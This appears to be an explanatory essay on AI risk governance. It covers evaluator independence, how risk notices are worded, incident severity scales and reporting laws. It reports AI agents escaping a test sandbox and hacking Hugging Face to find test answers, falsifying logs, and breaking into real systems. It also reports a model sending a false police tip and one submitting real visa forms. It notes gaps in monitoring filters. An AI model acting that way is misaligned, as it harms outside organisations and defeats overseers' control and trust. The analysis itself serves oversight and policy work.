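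It isn't yet clear how much difference Anthropic's narrower right to redact will make. Anthropic redacted the November study under the old, broad terms, and McCandlish described that study as separate from the new arrangement. Information about how fast research is going, and why, is central to judging the risk and is also among the company's most valuable secrets. If one of the categories in which redaction is still permitted covers this information, a report by METR's embedded staff could have the same gaps as the November study. The staff could object to the redactions publicly but couldn't publish the redacted information.

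Anthropic's evaluators are less independent than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic has compared them. Regulators station those examiners permanently inside large banks. The examiners work for the state, the law entitles them to see the bank's records, and the bank can't remove them. METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. Experts told Reuters that they worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

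Even the stronger version has a known weakness. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. People who share an office with the staff they assess, and need those staff to explain the data, will find it hard to stay detached. In the November study, two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have managed without them, but they also influenced what it understood. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce this problem, but would lose some of what they had learned.

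### Who can require a check

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor whom the company selects, pays and can replace would be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment.

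Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, large developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to use any. Developers who sign the European code of practice agree to have independent evaluators of their own choosing test their most capable models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

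A law modelled on the Gujarat trial would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. A regulator would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer at random, and pay it from a levy on the whole industry. The regulator would also send a second evaluator to repeat part of the work. There are probably too few qualified groups for random assignment today, and a developer could fairly refuse one that also works for a rival. But even if someone other than the developer chose from only three or four groups, an evaluator's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the company it had just reviewed.

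Back-checks will be harder to copy than random assignment. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again the next week, but two competent teams could read the same internal data and disagree, with one estimating that AI research is moving at 1.4 times its old speed and the other 1.9 times. An evaluator's pay therefore shouldn't depend on matching the second team's answer, as it did in Gujarat, because that would reward each team for giving the answer it expected from the other. The second team could instead check whether the data are complete, the calculations are right and the stated range is wide enough.

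## Writing the public notice

Most people who hear about a risk level will see only the notice announcing it or a news story about the notice. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) gave the correct level but described the change as covering "smaller hazards", such as models tampering with an organisation's systems. The rating actually concerns the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions contributes to a catastrophe.

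A notice should state what its level measures, its date and which models it covers. It should also give the evidence for the level, how confident whoever set the level is, who disagrees, what readers should do and when the notice expires.

### How readers interpret probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

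*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood these words as intended. According to Fordham University, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from IPCC reports. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) describes four groups. One saw only the sentences, another could consult the IPCC's table of meanings at any time, and two saw a numerical range beside each term. Volunteers usually understood the words as less extreme than the scientists intended.

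A later study repeated the comparison with 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Readers who had the table still gave answers too close to 50%. Putting the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought answers closer to the IPCC's meanings and helped readers tell the terms apart, according to Budescu (2016). Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even then only 40% of people gave matching percentages. Budescu told them that some readers' views about the climate may have influenced their answers.

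A notice should print the probability next to the risk term, not only in a glossary at the back. The IPCC's probability bands would be far too wide for AI catastrophes. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a danger of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in 2 million would get the same label. Bands that each span a factor of ten would work better, such as "low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year)". Printing the numbers makes the level-setter's meaning clearer but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

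### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a Risk Report on all its models every few months. The system card describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated alignment risk as "very low". The rating changed in the Risk Report of 14 August, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

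Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section of definitions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises its definition of misalignment but finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. He would lean towards "medium". Without defined boundaries between the levels, readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about what to call it.

The September card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed how its models had behaved in cyber tests. A reader can infer that Anthropic had become less sure of its case, but not that Fable 5.1 behaves worse than Opus 5. The first of the break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic began searching its test records for them on 23 July, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The Opus 5 card came out the next day. Much of the danger behind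 the August rating probably existed while the rating was still "very low", before Anthropic knew about the break-ins.

Greater uncertainty alone can justify raising a level. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but sees a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is about 1 in 9,000. If an embarrassing discovery raises that doubt from 10% to 30%, the average rises to about 1 in 3,000, although the developer's best guess is still 1 in 100,000.

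In August, Anthropic also became less confident about the risk from automated research, but kept that rating at "low". Both decisions may have been right, since one estimate could have been near the top of its band and the other near the middle. If Anthropic had published the bands and its estimates, outsiders could have checked this.

The words also don't show how large a change is. In April, Anthropic had rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* shows that Anthropic kept that wording for later models. So the risk had already risen once without changing level, and that rise may have been larger than the one in August. Someone who read only summaries could have missed the August change, because in May Anthropic (2026) had summarized the catastrophic risks from releasing Opus 4.8 as "low", while separately rating alignment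 risk as very low.

It's also unclear which dangers the total includes. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of very low. But thezvi objects that Anthropic had rated the danger from models that someone deliberately trains to misbehave as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic confined its main analysis to misalignment that arises by accident, which may explain the mismatch. A notice can prevent this confusion with one sentence on which dangers the level excludes.

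### Dates, models and disagreement

Anthropic's August rating described the situation on 15 July, a month before publication and nine days before the company released Opus 5. The rating did cover "Model 2", a more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A customer might reasonably have assumed that the rating applied only to the models on sale that day.

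METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a better opening. Its first lines give the assessment period, 16 February to 16 March, and state whether the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

Whoever sets the risk level also needs to correct old notices. In August, Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its classifiers against biological weapons over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic therefore raised the risk rating for known weapons in its February report from "very low" to "low". Someone who finds that report through a search engine needs to see the correction at the top.

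The notice should also include reviewers' disagreements. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one by their colleagues and one by METR. This is good practice, but few people will open three documents, so the notice itself should state the main objection in a sentence or two and give the level the dissenters would have chosen. Five analysts choosing level 2 is more reassuring than three choosing level 2 and two choosing level 4, although the median is the same.

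### Bulletins that expire

The United States replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no permanent level. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues a bulletin when it sees a need, and each bulletin names a threat and expires on a stated date.

DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) appeared on 22 June, the day after the United States attacked Iran. DHS warned that minor cyberattacks by pro-Iranian activists were likely and that hackers linked to the Iranian government might also attack. The bulletin was set to expire at 11:59 p.m. on 22 September. In its announcement, which Iowa Homeland Security reproduced in *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), DHS added that it knew of no specific credible threats and asked the public to report suspicious activity. This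 gave network managers more to act on than a colour level such as orange, although DHS did not give a probability for "likely".

The expiry date achieves little if the department keeps renewing the same warning. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022) reports that the bulletin of June 2022 was the sixth since January 2021, and that it described a "continued heightened threat environment". After a year and a half, readers can no longer tell from the word "heightened" how today differs from an ordinary day. In an earlier bulletin about armed drones, quoted by WSVN's *Homeland Security bulletin warns about armed drones threat to aviation*, DHS wrote of "a generational fight against terrorists", which is unlikely to end within a few months. Renewal is right if the danger persists, but each new bulletin should state the evidence for keeping the warning and what would end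 it.

Readers also can't tell what the absence of a bulletin means. The June 2025 bulletin was the first since the previous one expired in November 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By the next day DHS had published no warning, which HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticized. Tom Warrick, a former counterterrorism official at the department, later called the silence "baffling", according to Newswav's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office*. The department may have judged that the danger had not risen, or it may have failed to write a bulletin. If it had to publish on fixed dates, it would have to say so when nothing had changed.

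Some readers also mistake the expiry date for a forecast. In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland* (2025), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, took the expiry date on the June 2025 alert to mean that the threat would stay high "for at least the next three months". He also complained that DHS had issued the alert "without any context", by which he meant President Trump's part in causing the danger. A notice can avoid the misreading by stating that the date is a deadline for review. Better drafting won't resolve the complaint about context while a member of the president's cabinet issues the bulletins.

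### How much evidence to publish

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues that outsiders need the evidence behind a judgement of AI risk as well as the verdict. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor who endorses such a claim adds little more than a second opinion. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for themselves.

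She expects three benefits. Companies could reproduce one another's safety methods and learn whether they work, which is hard now because law and rivalry discourage them from sharing privately. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards. It would also be easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

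The August Risk Report shows what a verdict can leave out. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", partly because the company monitors how its staff use its models. thezvi reports that Anthropic's researchers read about 50 suspicious sessions a week, after an automated filter has removed most of the false alarms. In two of Anthropic's tests, that filter also removed most of the real problems. Reading the full arguments left thezvi slightly less confident that the risk was low. This supports Cotra's case, though it also gives a company a reason to publish only the verdict.

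The same details show why some evidence should stay secret. Anthropic described which kinds of activity it samples rarely or not at all, and a model or a disloyal employee could use that information to avoid being caught. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said it redacted text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify printing it. Anthropic later gave another reason for redacting METR's findings: they could help rivals go faster.

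That last reason conflicts with the first of Cotra's benefits. If a company publishes enough for a competitor to reproduce its safety methods, it may also reveal how to speed up research, since better monitoring lets a company hand more work to AI. The disagreement depends largely on whether companies can publish results without revealing methods, and often they can. A developer can publish how many real problems its monitoring catches without listing the gaps in that monitoring, or report that a model broke into a network without describing the flaw it used.

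Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. Where a risk level depends on secret evidence, the notice should state what kind of evidence is withheld, why, and who outside the company has seen it. Commercial sensitivity alone is the weakest reason for secrecy, because the company benefits while the public bears much of the risk.

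### Warnings as advertising

An AI company's warning about its model can help sales and still be true, so the commercial motive doesn't settle whether to believe it. Critics often complain that these warnings are really advertisements, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking must also be good at programming. The complaint has some merit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists safety next to performance among the improvements that customers can expect. The news that Anthropic had a model too strong to need releasing, or too risky to release, probably didn't hurt its reputation with investors.

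A developer's warning about its own model is better evidence of danger if issuing it obliges the developer to restrict the model. Suppose the publicity from a dramatic warning is worth 5 to any developer, and the restriction costs 8. A developer with a harmless model loses 3 by exaggerating the danger. If the model really is dangerous, restricting it also saves the developer an expected loss of 10, so the warning leaves it 7 better off. Only the developer with the dangerous model has a reason to warn, so readers can take the warning as a sign of danger. Without the obligation, both developers gain 5 by warning, and readers can't tell from the warning whether a model is dangerous.

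The content of a warning also helps to distinguish it from promotion. Anthropic disclosed unflattering facts when it admitted to the 133 million unfiltered exchanges and when it stated in the Fable 5.1 card that the safeguards will block some of its customers' harmless requests. Such disclosures don't prove sincerity, since a company can gain trust by admitting faults, but they are better evidence of it than boasts are. A genuine warning should also give readers a way to protect themselves without buying anything, and enough detail for someone else to check it. A claim that a model has the best safety scores to date may be accurate, but it should go in marketing material instead of a warning.

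### A model notice

The model in this notice, Heron 3, and its maker, Larkfield, are invented. An independent public office sets the risk level on a four-step scale that covers only cyberattacks.

| AI cyber risk notice | Heron 3 |
|---|---|
| Level | 3 of 4, up from 2. Level 3 means a 1% to 10% chance that, within three months, someone uses Heron 3 to shut down a hospital, water supply or power network for more than a day. The level takes account of current safeguards. |
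| Date and models | Issued 2 March 2027, on evidence up to 20 February. Covers Heron 3.0 and 3.1 as sold to the public. Does not cover stolen copies or unreleased models. |
| Evidence | Heron 3 broke into a copy of a hospital network without human help in 9 of 40 tests. Heron 2 did so in 1 of 40. Larkfield's safeguards stopped 92% of attempts at misuse. The office knows of no real attack. |
| Confidence | Moderate. The median estimate is 3%, and the seven analysts' estimates run from 0.5% to 8%. The tests used only one type of network. |
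| Disagreement | Two analysts would have kept level 2, because hospital staff would probably notice an attack that nobody was watching for in the test. Larkfield accepts the test results but estimates the chance at 0.5%. |
| What to do | Hospitals, water companies and power companies: install the listed security updates within seven days and keep a backup offline. Businesses using Heron 3: remove its access to any system it doesn't need. Everyone else: no action. |
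| Withheld | The software flaws that Heron 3 used and the ways around its safeguards, because attackers could copy them. A reviewer from outside the office and Larkfield has seen both and agrees that they support level 3. |
| Expiry | Noon on 2 June 2027. This is a deadline for review and does not predict when the danger will end. The office will publish a new notice by then even if nothing has changed. If it fails to do so, treat the level as unknown. |

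## Rating an incident and deciding when and whom to alert

After an AI incident, people need to know how serious it is and whether they have to act. The nuclear industry has rated events on a public scale since 1990, and the Fukushima accident showed how hard it is to rate a disaster in progress.

### The nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear Event Scale so that governments could describe events to the public in the same terms. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

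| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deviation | An event with no importance for safety |
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more than the legal yearly dose |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: backup power partly failed |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire disabled safety systems |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: an uncontrolled chain reaction killed two workers |
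| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979: part of the core melted |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957: a waste tank exploded |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

Raters consider how much radiation reached people and the environment, how badly the barriers inside the plant failed, and how many safety provisions were left. The event gets the highest level that any of these justifies. Lost safety provisions alone can't take an event above level 3, however close the plant came to an accident. The country where the event happened sets the level, not the IAEA, which asks to be told within 24 hours of any event at level 2 or above.

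On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The next day Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated reactor 1 at level 4. By 15 March France's regulator had publicly rated the accident at level 6. On 18 March Japan's regulator rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 separately, each at level 5. On 12 April it combined them into a single event and raised the rating to level 7.

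Releases of different radioactive substances are compared by converting them to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. Level 7 begins at the equivalent of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. In April, the regulator estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, and another Japanese government body estimated it at 630,000. Most of this had escaped in March, so the accident had probably qualified as level 7 for weeks.

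Some delay was unavoidable because experts had to reconstruct the release from computer models and scattered measurements. But the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so outsiders couldn't rule out that this had added to the delay. Japan replaced the regulator with a separate body in 2012.

The low early ratings probably did little harm to people near the plant, because evacuation did not depend on the ratings. By the evening of 12 March, when the provisional level was still 4, the government had told everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. An AI alert should also go out before anyone has agreed on a rating.

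### Scales for AI incidents

No government is known to rate AI incidents on a numbered public scale. The closest official scale is the US government's 2016 schema for cyber incidents, which runs from 0 (an event without consequences) to 5 (an imminent threat to essential services on a wide scale, to the stability of the government or to lives). The schema can be used to rate an incident in which an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) breaks into a hospital's computer systems, but it doesn't cover one in which an agent evades its operator's controls without attacking anyone.

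In 2024, the OECD proposed terms specifically for AI. An "AI incident" causes harm, a "serious" one causes death or comparable damage, and an "AI disaster" disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to harm, and it can also be serious. These terms cover more kinds of harm than the cyber schema, but a hazard's seriousness depends on how bad the harm could have been, not on how many safeguards were left. There is still no general agreement on terms. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that consistent terminology for classifying incidents was among the topics at a US government workshop in May 2026.

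A scale closer to the nuclear one would rate harm and control separately. The one below is an illustration, and nobody has adopted it.

| Level | Harm to outsiders | Control over the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It broke a limit, and another safeguard stopped it |
| 2 | Nuisance without lasting loss | It acted outside its limits, and its operator noticed within a day |
| 3 | Serious breach or loss at a few organisations | It acted outside its limits for more than a day before its operator noticed |
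| 4 | Deaths, or failure of an essential service | Its operator knew but could not stop it for a time |
| 5 | Many deaths, or failure of essential services across a country | Nobody could stop it |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful example. OpenAI's agents, taking a test of hacking skill, used an unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, an outsider could have rated the harm at 3 but could not have rated control, because nobody had publicly identified the agents' operator. The following week OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI had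 made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, so control would also be rated 3.

In August, investigators reported that about 700 agents had taken part. This was alarming, but it changes neither rating, because the number of agents isn't one of the scale's criteria. A designer who thinks that coordination between agents makes the next incident more dangerous would have to add coordination as a criterion.

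On 18 July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic didn't notice for ten weeks. This incident rates 2 for harm and 3 for control. If raters published only the higher number, as they do for nuclear events, the false tip and the attack by hundreds of agents would both be rated 3. An AI scale should therefore publish both numbers.

An AI incident scale should also drop the nuclear scale's cap on the rating of events that cause no harm. A reactor that has lost its safety provisions is safe again once engineers restore them, but an AI system that nobody can stop remains dangerous even if it has done no damage, and the public needs an alert at the highest level.

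Raters also have to decide what counts as one event, as Japan's regulator did when it combined three reactors. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. The author's own tally is over 80. Without a rule for grouping events, a rise in the number of incidents may only reflect a change in how they are counted.

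An AI incident may also have no single "country concerned". If an American company's agent breaks into an Australian system, both governments have a claim to rate the incident. Each could publish its own rating, and if the two differed, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

### What counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber security agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. These policies can be implicit.

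Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. His example is another of Anthropic's test models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. This was not a cyber incident under the usual definition, in which a computer system is the target, but it appears to qualify under the new one, in which the AI system is the source of the problem.

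Counting harmless events makes sense for the same reason that nuclear raters count lost safety provisions. Whether an escaped agent does damage may depend on what it happens to find, so investigators can learn little from the damage about the weakness that let the agent out.

The agencies exclude actions that an outsider directed from control incidents. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or if someone has secretly trained it to misbehave when it receives a signal, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. The attack may still be a cyber incident, but it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is useful for learning from incidents, because a model that ignores its limits needs a different fix from one that attackers can fool.

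It is less useful for alerts. TechRadar's author objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for companies that agents harm. He sells security products to such companies, but he has a point. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital needs to disconnect it, whoever gave the order. Alerts should therefore depend on an event's effect, and investigators can classify its cause afterwards. NIST may eventually cover both kinds of event. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate parts of its revised guidance for cyber attacks involving AI and for misuse and malfunction.

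The word "uninstructed" will cause disputes when the task itself is hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objected to descriptions of OpenAI's agents as "rogue" because they were doing a task with access that OpenAI had given them. Her criticism of the word is fair, but an instruction to score well on a test doesn't include permission to attack a real company, which is why the agencies cover implicit limits. They also list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident, so a developer can't exclude an event by showing that its own staff had misconfigured the test.

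Anthropic's three break-ins are harder to classify. According to TechRadar, Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. The models attacked as instructed but hit real targets. Whether the action was "uninstructed" may depend on what the models could tell about their environment, and establishing that takes a long investigation. The organisations they hit needed to know about the attacks well before such an investigation could finish.

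The agencies define a near-miss separately, as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Read broadly, this definition could cover thousands of blocked actions a day. A developer could limit individual reports to events in which only one safeguard was left, and publish monthly totals for the rest.

### From the event to the public

Hoefer notes that a case like the false police tip involves at least three delays. The table separates the time from the event until the developer detects it, from detection until those affected are notified, and from that notice until publication. Some dates are known only to the month, so some intervals are ranges.

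| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer detects it | 20 July | August | 28 September |
| Affected party knows | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 10 September | Early October |
| Public knows | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 September or later | By 9 October |
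| Event to detection | 9 days | 44 to 74 days | 72 days |
| Detection to notice | None: the victim knew first | 10 to 40 days | 3 to 11 days |
| Notice to publication | None: the victim published first | Unclear | 8 days at most |

TechRadar gives the date of the tip, the 72 days it went undetected, and the 84 days between the breach of the Medicare portal and OpenAI's notice to Australia. Counting back from the notice on 10 September puts the breach on 18 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer says the Hugging Face episode lasted five days, during which the agents also broke into other computers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July.

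In the Australian and Philadelphia cases, the longest delay came before the developer knew anything. Philadelphia's police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time was spent on detection, so a shorter reporting deadline would have done little to reduce the delay.

Searching the records more often would shorten the delay before an incident is reported much more than a tighter deadline would. If a developer checks its agents' records every 90 days, an incident goes undetected for 45 days on average. Weekly checks shorten that by more than 41 days, to three and a half. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three shortens the delay by 12 days at most. A deadline that starts at detection also gives a company a reason not to look, so a reporting law needs to set a minimum search schedule.

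The law must also define when an incident counts as detected. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress again asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, which Anthropic had not answered the first time. If a contractor saw strange network traffic in May and ignored it, a company could still claim to have detected the incident in July. The time allowed for reporting should start when anyone working for the developer, including contractors, sees something that a competent person would investigate.

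Early publication also helps other developers find their own incidents. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for similar cases. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found the three break-ins by its models, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests*. OpenAI's first announcement was short and preliminary, but if the company had waited for its full technical report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started searching five weeks later than it did.

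A first notice should therefore contain only what people need to act and a date for the next update. Those affected should get it first, including anyone whose system the agent only passed through, as the federal guidance recommends. The authorities and other developers who run similar tests should get it next. The public announcement can wait a few days if making it early would reveal an unfixed flaw, although the guidance asks for public details "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

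### Who has to report what

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, applies to "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.
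- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline. The EU has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. For those models, the AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days.

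| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No release under public-records law; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
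| RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | Broadly modelled on California's | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect trade secrets | Starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others |
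| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | The same harms; the code adds serious cyber breaches | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | Duty in force since August 2025; the code is voluntary |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, and the law also has a 24-hour rule. An opinion piece in The Progressive overlooks both when it complains that companies get 15 days after a catastrophe to report it. The law's triggers for reporting are a bigger weakness. None of the three incidents in the table of clocks is known to have killed or injured anyone. Only the Hugging Face incident seems to have a chance of qualifying, under the clause on deception. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report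 that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI could still argue that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law, the first of its kind in the United States, appears to miss most of the events that caused alarm in 2026.

The EU code's five-day deadline for cyber breaches suits those events better than the 15-day rule. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September. Under a five-day deadline, its notice would have been due by 5 September even if it had learned of the breach as late as 31 August. The 15-day rule would have allowed notice on 10 September if OpenAI had found the breach in the last week of August.

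The White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It calls this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reported statement did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what the penalties would be. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build the reporting system, which Stan reports should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). On 17 October the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. For now, the demand has no published deadline, definition or fine.

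### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have tried to set up an emergency channel for AI. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials took up the idea of a channel again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

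In September the US and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, head the wider dialogue, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In November Bessent still described the channel as being established, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Three days later, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement that humans must be involved in major military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* does not mention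 the incident channel.

The experts VOA interviewed had different triggers in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but would also produce many more messages, and each would give a rival information about a weakness. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about, so the channel depends on these domestic rules, which Washington hasn't written yet.

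A 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted within five months of Chernobyl, offers a precedent. It applies when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. A similar trigger for AI would be an agent that has gained access to an essential service in the other country, or is likely to. This would exclude most laboratory mishaps, which neither government would want to share.

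### Candour and liability

A useful incident report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. In National Law Review, lawyers advise developers to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is ordinary advice, but it may keep the frankest documents from the people who could learn from them.

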